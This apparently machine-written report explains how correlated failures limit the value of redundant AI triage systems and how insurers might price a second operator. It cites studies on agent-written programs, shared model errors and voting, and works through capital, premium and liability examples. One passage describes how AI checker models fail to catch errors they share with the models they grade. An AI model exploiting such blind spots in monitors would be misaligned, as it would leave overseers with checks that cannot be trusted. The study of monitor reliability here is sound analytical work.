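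For a checker, R is the rate at which it misses the first system's own errors divided by the rate at which it misses errors that testers planted independently. Suppose a checking model misses 30% of the triage system's own errors but 10% of planted ones. R is then 3, and of the 80 heart attacks a year that the system ranks too low, the checker would miss 24, not the 8 expected from its miss rate on planted errors. Ghanem expects human checkers to lose independence too if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own, but this hypothesis has only indirect support. If it is right, the nurse should judge each patient before looking at the ranking.

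### When a tenth of failures are shared

Engineers often model common causes by splitting each system's failures into those it has alone and those that hit both systems. Suppose each operator is down 1% of the time, and a tenth of that downtime has a shared cause. Both are then down for the shared 0.1%, plus the times when their separate failures (0.9% each) happen to coincide:

0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.108%

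The chance that both systems fail is about eleven times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently, so an insurer that assumed independence would badly underprice cover for the pair. That chance is still only about one-ninth of the chance of failure when relying on one operator.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail | R | Compared with one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1 | 100 times better |
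| 1% | 0.02% | 2 | 50 times better |
| 10% | 0.108% | 11 | 9 times better |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 | 2 times better |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | No better |

If the same shared causes hit all three operators, adding the third lowers the chance that all of them are down only from 0.108% to just over 0.1%, and adding more operators cannot bring it below 0.1%. Removing half of the shared causes would lower that chance far more.

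R by itself is a poor measure of safety. Suppose both operators improve their maintenance, and their separate failures fall from 0.9% to 0.4%. They are now down together 0.102% of the time, slightly less than before, yet R rises from 11 to about 41 because the joint rate expected under independence has fallen much more. The joint failure rate is a useful figure for the hospital group, and R measures how wrong an estimate of it would be if it were made by multiplying the two operators' failure rates.

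Joint failures also become harder to measure as systems become more reliable. If two programs each fail once in a million uses and are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion, and nobody can run enough tests to check that. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that at very high reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming independence, and the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace them. Triage systems that each miss 4% of heart attacks fail often enough to test. A test on 10,000 heart attack cases should find about 16 joint misses if the systems are independent and about 97 if they are correlated as in the example.

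### Programs written separately

*N-version programming*, which dates from the 1970s, means running several versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs. It assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a program, without communicating, that had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

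The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Combining programs can still be worthwhile when their failures are not independent.

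*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test programs by themselves. Five agent systems, using 23 models, wrote 69 programs to the 1986 specification in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random cases. The table compares the number of cases on which at least two programs failed with the number expected if the programs failed independently.

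| Programs | Number | Expected | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 | 3.7 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 | 17 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 | 85 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 | 155 |

The overall ratio of 3.7 makes the programs look more independent than they are, because one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. The repeated count of 419 is more informative than the ratio. There were only 429 such cases in total, so at least 399 must be the same in all three languages.

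Most of these failures came from one mathematical mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. A smaller group of failures came from a passage in the specification that left open how to measure an angle.

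Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that voting among agent-written programs is useful. But much of the improvement came from outvoting the one poor program, without which single programs would have averaged 173 failures. Voting also raised the share that never failed, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. None of the 11 programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests ever failed, so a buyer who happened to choose Codex would have done better with one program than with the average group of three.

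The Ron experiment used a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, selected for moderate difficulty. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, following three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs.

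On average, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed, this rose to 71.8%. Single solutions were fully correct 88% of the time, a vote of three 90%, and a vote of five 91%. If failures had been independent, a vote of five would have been correct roughly 95% of the time, so voting achieved less than half of the gain that independence would have allowed.

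What the voters had in common mattered a great deal:

| Five voters share | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| The same model | 24% |
| The same programming language | 37% |
| The same style of instruction | 42% |
| None of these necessarily | 44% |

This is a problem for a hospital group whose two operators run the same model with different instructions. Pairing different models helped more, but even the best pair scored 97%, below the 98% its stronger member scored alone.

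Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two systems that fail on different cases in a small test can therefore look independent and still share a weakness that a new kind of case would expose in both.

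The researchers argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because each has a clear specification and one right answer. That seems right for the specification, since real requirements are vaguer and leave more room for models to misread them in the same way. The results may still overstate the problem for today's strongest models, because the study left out the largest models, and the stronger ones it included failed in ways less similar to other models.

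### Models answering the same questions

Triage is more like answering a question than writing a program, so tests of language models (foundation models that read and write text) are closer to the hospital's case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. In another collection, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

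Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Random choice is a low baseline because a good exam question includes a tempting wrong answer, which people who get the question wrong also tend to choose. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it cannot be used to calculate R, which depends on how often both are wrong. Agreement on the same wrong answer matters most when models vote, because wrong models can win a majority only if they agree. But if two systems both rank a heart attack patient's case too low, the harm is the same whether or not their wrong diagnoses match.

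Comparing all answers instead has its own problem, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independence predicts, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models with slightly different probabilities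 do not count as completely disagreeing.

Kim's finding that accurate models share more mistakes and Nogueira's finding that stronger models fail less alike can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Kim's team measured whether two wrong models give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira's measured whether two programs fail on the same inputs. Strong models may fail together less often and still give the same wrong answer when they do. Nobody has established whether this is true for triage, so the hospital group would have to test the models it plans to use.

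When models share mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

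Part of the vote's deficit comes from including weak models, some of which scored below 60%. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75%. But 15 independent models with that average would have scored about 98% by majority vote, so weak models alone cannot explain why the actual vote scored only 84%. Manrique and colleagues also report that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. With 15 models and four options, however, at least one is likely to be right even by luck, and the vote does not identify which one.

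Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is really worth. Nine models from seven families judged such things as whether one sentence follows from another. With k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ (phi), the number of effective votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On the main task, the average correlation between the models' errors (φ) was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Likewise, an insurer's pool of policies whose losses have an average correlation of r is never steadier than 1/r independent policies. The panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The best single model beat the panel on two tasks and practically tied with it on the third.

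Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed on many items. The comparison with the best single model also relies on hindsight, because different models came first on different tasks. A buyer who had to choose beforehand might have picked one that did worse than the panel.

Choosing dissimilar models helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models from 20 providers. They used file compression to measure how similar the models' texts were, because texts that share patterns compress better together. They then picked the 200 most diverse groups of five models and tested them on ten sets of unrelated questions. Majority votes in these groups gave slightly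 more right answers than in equally capable groups, and fewer wrong ones (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7).

A cut of one wrong answer in ten is modest, and Tieman and Markou attribute this partly to the limited diversity among current models. But their method lets a buyer compare models using a sample of each model's writing, without first collecting thousands of cases with known answers.

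In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. The 0.77 therefore reflects both shared bias and the unpredictability of the events.

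Models that make the same mistakes are also worse at checking each other. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others' answers and compared the grades with the true answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They often overrated models from the same company even more. If a hospital group uses one version of a model to check another, the checker will probably approve some of the errors it is meant to catch.

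### Which failures do operators share?

All of these experiments concern wrong answers. A triage system can also stop working, and separate operators protect better against that than against wrong answers. The table shows, for each main type of failure, whether a second operator helps and whether it matters if that operator uses a different provider's model.

| Failure | Two operators, same model | Two operators, different providers' models |
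|---|---|---|
| Broken hardware | Independent | Independent |
| Mistake by an operator's staff | Mostly independent | Mostly independent |
| Local power or network outage | Independent if the sites are far apart | Independent if the sites are far apart |
| Outage at a cloud company | Shared if both depend on it | Shared if both depend on it |
| Bug in common software | Shared if both use it | Shared if both use it |
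| Provider's outage or withdrawal of a model | Shared, unless each runs its own copy | Mostly independent |
| Blind spot from training data | Shared | Partly shared |
| Mistake in the specification | Shared | Shared |

Independence is most plausible for hardware, where even two disks of the same age wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* treats it as generally accepted that parts wear out independently, which is why spare hardware works so well, but cautions that the same cannot be assumed for software. Two copies of a program contain the same bug from the first day.

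Many interruptions in AI services seem to come from failures that are relatively independent across operators. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in language-model services. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by people who ran downloadable models themselves, and traced the main difficulties to the surrounding software, settings and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. Operators with their own servers and engineers would have many of these problems at different times.

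Neither study measured whether different operators failed at the same time. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model. Infrastructure failures can have a cause that operators share. If both of the hospital's operators rent servers from Amazon, an outage like the one in October 2025 could stop both. Two operators with separate buildings and staff may also use the same inference engine, and a faulty update to it could reach both on the same day, as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached its customers.

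The studies also count only failures that somebody noticed, so even if a large share of recorded failures are independent, wrong rankings may not be.

Changing providers removes some shared causes of wrong rankings but not all. Ghanem points out that a different vendor brings a different training procedure and perhaps a different line of models, but the training data usually overlaps. If medical texts on the internet describe heart attacks mainly as they appear in men, models from several companies may miss heart attacks in the same women. A checker that works differently is more likely to help, such as a fixed rule that sends every patient with an abnormal heart tracing to a doctor, regardless of the model's ranking. The rule would miss patients with normal tracings, but it would not repeat errors the model learned in training.

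Using different operators or models does not protect against a mistake in the specification. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test concerned an official resolution that none of the models had received, so adding models to the vote could not supply it. If the hospital group instructs every operator to give low priority to patients without chest pain, all the copies may apply the rule correctly and agree on the wrong ranking. A checker that works from the same instruction would approve that ranking. Finding the mistake takes someone with the authority to question the rule, such as a cardiologist who reviews the patients whose heart attacks the hospital recognised too late.

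## What proof of redundancy would justify a lower premium?

The hospital group's second operator makes it less likely that triage stops, so the group could reasonably ask its insurer for a discount. No insurer appears to have published rates that include a discount for running an AI system across several operators, and no published claims study appears to measure what such redundancy saves. Some customers may get a discount anyway, because insurers negotiate many commercial policies in private. Leung and colleagues think a second source of models can make losses more independent, but stress that its capacity must be "real rather than nominal".

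Without a tariff or a claims record, an underwriter has to judge whether the backup would work and how much it would reduce the insurer's costs.

### The evidence an underwriter would need

| Evidence | What it would show about the hospital group |
|---|---|
| A map of shared dependencies | Whether both operators use the same model, cloud company or login service |
| Dated failover tests under real load | Whether the second operator can take over at the busiest hour, and how quickly |
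| Deliberate fault injection | Whether anyone notices a fault that does not stop the system |
| R for each type of failure | How far joint failures exceed what independence predicts |
| Tamper-evident logs | What each operator's system did, in a record that neither can secretly rewrite |
| An auditor the operators do not control | Whether someone with no stake in a pass has checked the results |
| Retests after every model update | Whether the evidence still describes the system in use |

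The map comes first because the auditor uses it to choose which failures to test. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, model ancestry, training process and vendor, surrounding tools and instructions, method of checking, and the standard they check against. An auditor can compare the two operators' tools and instructions directly, but needs the model providers' help to find out what the models were trained on.

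If the providers won't help, the compression method of Tieman and Markou offers a rough screen, since it needs only samples of each model's writing. They found that differences in meaning between two models' answers did not predict fewer shared mistakes once they accounted for differences in how the text was built. Models that give quite different answers can therefore still share blind spots. The method has only been tried on exam-style questions, so it could flag a pair of models as possibly sharing blind spots but couldn't rule them out.

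A failover test should be dated and run under a realistic load. Suppose the second operator can rank 60 patients an hour, and the group's hospitals receive 100 an hour on a Monday morning. A test at 3am, with 20 patients an hour, would succeed but provide very little evidence that the operator could handle Monday's load. The test should also record how long the switch took and whether the second operator received the patients already in the queue.

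Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. Trout and colleagues call it chaos testing and note that Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered it. At the hospital group, a tester might replace one operator's rankings with plausible wrong ones on a copy of the system and see whether the second operator or a nurse notices. Switching the first operator off would not test this, because everyone can see when a system is off. The tester should also disable, one at a time, the things the map shows both operators using.

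Ghanem recommends reporting the coincident-failure ratio, R, separately for each type of failure, with confidence intervals. An average across types would hide the differences between them. If both operators run identical copies of one model, R may be close to 1 for broken hardware but would be 25 for wrong rankings. Both copies would miss the same 4% of heart attacks, while independent systems would both miss only 0.16%.

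The intervals can be wide. In a test on 1,000 heart attack cases, the pair of triage systems whose R was about 6 would both miss about ten. A count of ten is compatible with an expected count from 5 to 18, so R could lie between about 3 and 11, even if each system's own miss rate were known exactly. With 10,000 cases, the range narrows to between about 5 and 7.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and breaks the chain, and the operators can't hide the change if the insurer regularly receives a copy of the latest fingerprint. Zhu wants logs, approval records and version histories to be part of the insurance contract because they often show what caused a loss. The chain only proves that nobody altered an entry later. An operator could still have written a false entry, so the hospital group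 should keep its own record of what it sent and received.

For the auditor, Ghanem cites the engineering standard IEEE 1012, which calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. An auditor could meet these conditions and still share the system's blind spots, for example by grading the system's rankings with the same model. Ghanem also warns that a test set stops being useful once someone can tune a system to it, so the auditor should keep the cases secret and change them regularly.

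An update to either operator's model can change R. Retesting is easier if the operators update on different days. If the first runs a new version for a week before the second adopts it, a bad update affects only one of them, as long as someone notices the problem within that week.

### How many clean tests are enough

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

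(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this rule, 300 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 without a joint failure are enough to show a joint failure rate below 0.1%. Showing a joint failure rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 trials if one joint failure occurs and about 6,300 if two occur.

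An insurer that required 3,000 trials without a joint failure would reject many pairs of operators that meet the 0.1% limit. A pair needs a true joint failure rate of about 0.007% to have an 80% chance of passing. The pair in the earlier example, with a true rate of 0.108%, would have only a 4% chance.

A test for wrong rankings can use each past patient's case as a trial, and a computer can run 3,000 of these cases overnight. Interruptions take much longer to study, because if each day counts as one trial, 3,000 days without an interruption take more than eight years.

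If records show that the first operator is down 1% of the time, a tempting shortcut is for the group to show only that the second is also down on fewer than 10% of those occasions. Both would then be down together less than 0.1% of the time. About 30 trials without a failure of the second operator would seem to be enough.

However, those trials have to be real failures. In the example, the second operator is down about 10.8% of the time when the first is down, mostly because of shared causes. When a tester switches off the first operator on an ordinary day, the second is down only about 1% of the time. There is a 74% chance that thirty such drills would all succeed, even though the pair does not meet the standard. The drills test whether the switch works, but to learn about shared causes, the insurer needs real outages, or faults injected into the things both operators use.

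Years without a claim can mislead an insurer in a similar way. If 1,000 hospital groups rely on the same two operators for three years and none has a loss, the insurer has only three clean trials, not 3,000, because a joint failure would have hit every group at once. The yearly chance of a joint failure could still be as high as 63%.

The 3/n rule also requires trials that resemble real use, which rules out most benchmark questions. In the earlier example, the two triage systems jointly missed only 0.01% of heart attacks with typical symptoms, but 0.97% of all heart attacks. A test of 3,000 typical cases would have a 74% chance of showing no joint misses, even though the real rate is almost ten times the 0.1% limit.

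Benchmark designers choose questions that tell models apart, and they have no reason to match the mix of patients at a particular hospital. Many questions may also be variations on a few templates, in which case 3,000 of them provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for comparing systems and spotting trends, but less useful for "pricing a specific deployment".

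### How far the premium should fall

If the evidence is good enough for the insurer to accept the 0.108% figure, its value depends on how the insurer holds capital.

In the example of 1,000 hospital groups with $1 million of cover each, let all of them now rely on a single operator, which has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that costs every group $1 million. As with the shared model, the premium before expenses is $89,200. Then all 1,000 groups add the same second operator. If a tenth of each operator's failures have a shared cause, as before, the yearly chance that both fail is 0.108%. (This slightly overstates the danger, because it counts two separate failures in one year as a joint failure even if they happen months apart.)

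| Per hospital group | One operator | Two operators, capital for the full $1 billion | Two operators, capital for a 1-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| Cost of capital | $79,200 | $79,900 | $0 |
| Premium before expenses | $89,200 | $81,000 | $1,080 |
| Change | – | −9% | −99% |

The expected loss falls by 89% in both cases. But an insurer that wants to survive the failure still needs as much money as before, just as it would with a single provider that fails less often. It needs slightly more capital, because the lower premiums cover less of the $1 billion.

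An insurer that prepares only for a 1-in-200 year can ignore the joint failure, because its annual chance of 0.108% is below the 0.5% threshold. Over 20 years, however, the insurer would have about a 2% chance of going bankrupt from a joint failure.

The 99% discount also depends heavily on the share of the operators' failures that have a common cause, which nobody can estimate precisely. If that share were half instead of a tenth, the yearly chance of a joint failure would be just over 0.5%. A joint failure would then count towards the 1-in-200-year loss, and the premium would rise from $1,080 to about $84,600.

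Regulators may not let an insurer ignore a cloud outage, even an unlikely one. Lopez and Nkameni (2026) point out in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* that the European Union's insurance supervisor lists a cloud outage as a key scenario for testing whether cyber insurers could survive a crisis. The test assumes that the outage has happened, so showing that it is unlikely doesn't help an insurer pass. For insurers facing such a test, the 9% discount is the more realistic figure.

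The discount is small because a second operator protects only against failures that strike one operator at a time. Insurers can cover such failures cheaply if they affect different customers at different times. Failures that both operators share remain, and they account for most of the capital insurers must hold.

### When customers use different operators

The result changes if the hospital groups don't all depend on the same two companies. In the table below, the cautious insurer holds enough capital for both a 1-in-200 year and the worst single event, while the other insurer holds enough only for a 1-in-200 year. Unless otherwise noted, different operators or pairs fail independently.

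| How the 1,000 groups are served | Worst single event | Premium from the cautious insurer | Premium from the other insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator for all | $1 billion | $89,200 | $89,200 |
| The same two operators for all | $1 billion | $81,000 | $1,080 |
| Ten operators, 100 groups each, no backup | $100 million | $17,200 | $17,200 |
| Ten separate pairs, 100 groups each | $100 million | $9,000 | $9,000 |
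| Ten separate pairs whose shared failures all come from one provider | $1 billion | $81,000 | $1,080 |
| A separate pair for every group | $1 million | $1,400 | $1,400 |

Spreading customers over ten operators without backup lowers the cautious insurer's premium far more than giving everyone the same backup. Redundancy also becomes more valuable once customers are spread out, cutting the premium from $17,200 to $9,000 with ten pairs, and from about $10,700 to $1,400 when every group has its own pair.

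The other insurer charges more for ten separate pairs than for one pair that serves everyone, although the ten pairs are much safer. With ten pairs, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.1% a year, so a 1-in-200 year includes a $100 million loss. The only possible loss with one pair is $1 billion, which is too rare to be included. An insurer that relied on this standard alone would give customers lower premiums for depending on the same two operators.

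The ten pairs also have to be spread across model providers. If they all run the same model and their shared failures come from it, the worst event still costs $1 billion and the cautious insurer still charges $81,000.

Ten separate pairs also require twenty operators, and the market may not have that many good ones. Five operators can form ten different pairs, but each operator then belongs to four of them, so an outage at one leaves 400 hospital groups with only one remaining operator each.

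No hospital group can arrange this spread by itself, and a discount based only on the group's own backup wouldn't encourage it. Lopez and Nkameni suggest that insurers set targets for their total exposure to each cloud provider and adjust that exposure as they take on new business, instead of rejecting individual customers over their choice of provider. An insurer could also offer a larger discount for a backup that few of its other customers use.

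### Precedents for engineering credits

Sprinklers are the best-documented case of insurers lowering premiums for a safety feature. The Metal Building Manufacturers Association's *Will A Sprinkler System Pay For Itself In Insurance Cost Savings?* (2020) uses figures from 1996 to work through three versions of a metal building. Each building is worth $750,000, has contents worth $400,000 and would cost $31,250 to fit with sprinklers.

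| Type of building | Premium without sprinklers | Premium with sprinklers | Reduction | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-burning insulation | $13,700 | $3,630 | 74% | 3.1 |
| Fire-resistant walls | $5,693 | $2,035 | 64% | 8.5 |
| Unprotected foam panels | $18,045 | $4,675 | 74% | 2.3 |

The association presents sprinklers as a selling point for metal buildings, so it may have chosen favourable examples. It also calculates the premiums from loss costs, which cover expected claims but leave out most of an insurer's expenses and its cost of capital. The reductions can therefore be compared with the 89% fall in expected loss for the hospital groups, but the full premium could fall by less.

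Credits for homes are much lower. ISO, which also writes the AI exclusions, allows at most 13% for full sprinkler protection in its standard home insurance programmes. One likely reason is that a home policy also covers theft, storms and liability, which sprinklers don't affect. A hospital's AI policy would also cover losses that redundancy doesn't affect. If interruptions accounted for a fifth of the premium, cutting that part by 89% would lower the whole premium by about 18%.

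Insurers don't give full credit just because a building has sprinklers. Under the ISO schedule that the association describes, a standard system starts with 100 points and loses some for each deficiency. The rating also depends on whether the system has one water supply or two, and on whether its alarm alerts someone outside the building. ISO's *The building has a sprinkler, now what?* explains that its engineers estimate whether a system would contain a fire given what the building's occupants do there. Verisk's *Sprinklered Property Report* covers the system's maintenance and testing and any areas without sprinklers, and recommends improvements that may lower the owner's rating costs.

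Some American states require such credits. The Rhode Island General Laws' *Premium reduction for fire code safety prevention* (2017) covers commercial customers who "install and maintain" equipment shown to reduce fire losses. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Premium credit or discount provision* (2001) requires an insurer's discount for sprinklers to reflect the savings the insurer expects. If a similar rule applied to AI redundancy, the same hospital group could be entitled to a credit of $8,200 from one insurer and $88,100 from another, depending on how much capital each would hold.

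Industrial insurers go further with "highly protected risks", which are factories and warehouses with sprinklers, reliable water supplies and regular inspections by the insurer's engineers. The practice goes back to the Rhode Island mill owner Zachariah Allen, who made his mill safer but could not get a lower premium for it. In 1835 he and other mill owners founded their own insurer, which accepted only well-protected mills.

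Trout and colleagues propose a similar score for AI agents, modeled on two kinds of ISO ratings. One rates local fire services from 0 to 105.5 points, and the other rates building codes using more than 1,200 pieces of data. They cite an estimate that updating building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. But these ratings draw on more than a century of fires, and most buildings burn separately. The ratings are therefore a good precedent for crediting a backup against a local failure, but a much weaker one for crediting a backup that depends on the same provider as the system it backs up.

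Backup sites are closer to the hospital group's case. A customer who can resume work elsewhere has a smaller business interruption claim. Lopez and Nkameni model this for cloud outages. In their model, a company loses a fixed amount each day until its backup starts, then a fraction of that amount until the cloud service returns. Its losses then decline steadily to zero during recovery.

Suppose an outage lasts four days, recovery takes two more, and the backup cuts the daily loss by 60%. Under their formula, a backup that starts after one day reduces the total loss by 48%, and one that starts after three days reduces it by 24%. An underwriter would therefore want to know whether the backup works and how quickly it starts.

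The smaller apparent benefit in their simulated portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized companies greatly understates how much a backup saves in an outage of a given length. In one version, average losses were about €5,300 with a backup and €6,200 without, a difference of 15%. The companies counted as having a backup were those whose backup started before the outage ended, so they had mostly suffered longer outages, averaging 2.8 days compared with 1.4 days for the rest.

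Cyber insurance is a less useful guide. The discounts of up to 25% for excellent security include no separate figure for a second supplier. Zhu also notes that many cyber policies pay only after a security breach or similar event. A second operator saves the insurer nothing on ordinary outages that the policy excludes.

The same problem arises if insurers follow the advice of Trout and colleagues to exclude foundation model failures for now. A hospital group that pays for a second provider would be protecting itself against losses its insurer already excludes, so it would have no claim to a discount. It could instead ask the insurer to remove the exclusion. For a group worried about a long outage, getting that cover back might be worth more than a few percent off the premium.

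### Is a second operator worth its cost?

If a second operator costs the hospital group $50,000 a year, the cautious insurer's discount of $8,200 covers only about a sixth of that. However, redundancy also reduces the losses that the group bears itself. In the earlier example of a 72-hour outage, each group lost $3.6 million and its insurer paid $1 million. If the yearly chance of such an outage falls from 1% to 0.108%, the group saves an average of about $23,200 a year on the remaining $2.6 million. With the discount, a second operator is worth about $31,400 a year to the group. The group might still pay $50,000 to protect its patients, but these savings alone would not justify it.

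A second operator also gives attackers another place to steal patient records. Suppose each operator has a 1% yearly chance of a leak that would cost the group $1 million. Adding the second operator raises the expected loss from leaks by about $9,900 a year, more than the $8,920 it saves on interruptions. An insurer that covered both leaks and interruptions might reasonably charge the group more. The group could limit the danger by sending the second operator only the symptoms and measurements it needs, without names, although this would make it harder to match rankings to patients after a switch.

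Insurers may also have little reason to encourage redundancy. Lopez and Nkameni assume that premiums are proportional to expected losses, so riskier customers bring in more profit on average. When they calculated the best mix of cloud providers for an insurer with a profit target, the largest share in most cases went to the least reliable provider, whose customers had an 81% chance of an interruption each year. With a 20% profit margin on expected losses, an insurer would earn $2,000 a year from a hospital group with one operator and $216 from a group with two. Competition could still force insurers to offer a discount.

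### Which operator is liable?

Suppose the first operator's system crashes, the second takes over with an hour-old copy of the queue, and a patient who arrived during that hour waits too long. The first operator can argue that the backup should have had the patient's record, while the second can argue that the first never sent it. Both failures were necessary for the harm, and the hospital group also chose the arrangement. Zhu notes that in many places the law has not settled how to divide liability among a model's developer, the company that hosts it and the business that uses it.

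The dispute matters to the insurer, which may try to recover its payment from whoever was at fault. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators could rerun the original requests on the foundation model alone to find out whether the model or the software around it caused the error. They expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work. In this case, rerunning the model wouldn't help because the problem was a missing record.

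Even the number of events can be disputed. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. If the first operator's crash and the second operator's outdated queue count as separate events, the hospital group might have to pay its $100,000 retention twice, but it might also be able to claim up to the policy limit twice.

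The parties can settle much of this beforehand. Zhu describes Vanguard AI, a joint product from Chaucer and Armilla with rules for dividing a loss among cyber, technology and AI cover. The hospital group's contracts could similarly specify who runs the switch, who keeps the queue up to date, and how the operators share a loss if the logs don't show who caused it.

An operator's promise to compensate the group may also be worth less than it seems. If the operator pays in service credits, the customer benefits only from those it can use. *TokenBank* (2026), which proposes financial infrastructure for AI services, expresses the customer's remaining cost as:

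cost = loss + premium − (share of the credit it can use × credit)

A hospital group that left the operator after the failure could not use any of the credit, so it would bear the whole loss in addition to the premium it had paid.

### Redundancy that exists only on paper

In 2021, a fire destroyed a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud. Lopez and Nkameni report that some customers' backups were in the building that burned down. Those customers could have truthfully stated on a questionnaire that they had backups.

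A second route to the same AI provider can be just as misleading. In *TokenBank*'s experiments, such a route let the system recover from local faults but not from an outage that affected both routes.

Trout and colleagues say that most companies that build AI applications keep backups ready with a different provider, but they cite no evidence for this. If they are right, the failure of one provider would be less damaging than its market share suggests. An underwriter would still need to know how many of those backups have ever handled a full day's workload. A backup that worked when the company set it up may have since stopped working because someone changed the main model's instructions without updating the backup's.

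The insurer could therefore make the discount depend on regular tests and return the premium to its normal level if the group misses one. This is safer for the group than a term that cancels the cover when a backup lapses, because under that term the group might learn that it was uninsured only after both operators had failed.

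## Who pays for AI losses that insurers will not take?

When a loss exceeds the available insurance, whoever is legally responsible has to pay the rest, and the injured person bears whatever that party can't pay. In the earlier example of a $20 million judgment, the hospital group's policy paid $5 million and the group owed the other $15 million. The group can ask the triage system's operator to contribute, and the operator can ask the model's provider, but their contracts probably entitle them to very little.

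Suppose the group pays the operator $50,000 a year, and the operator spends $10,000 of that on the provider's model. If each contract limits liability to a year's fees, the judgment is divided like this:

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hospital group's insurer | $5,000,000 |
| Provider | $10,000 at most |
| Operator | $40,000 at most |
| Hospital group | $14,950,000 or more |

### What providers' contracts offer

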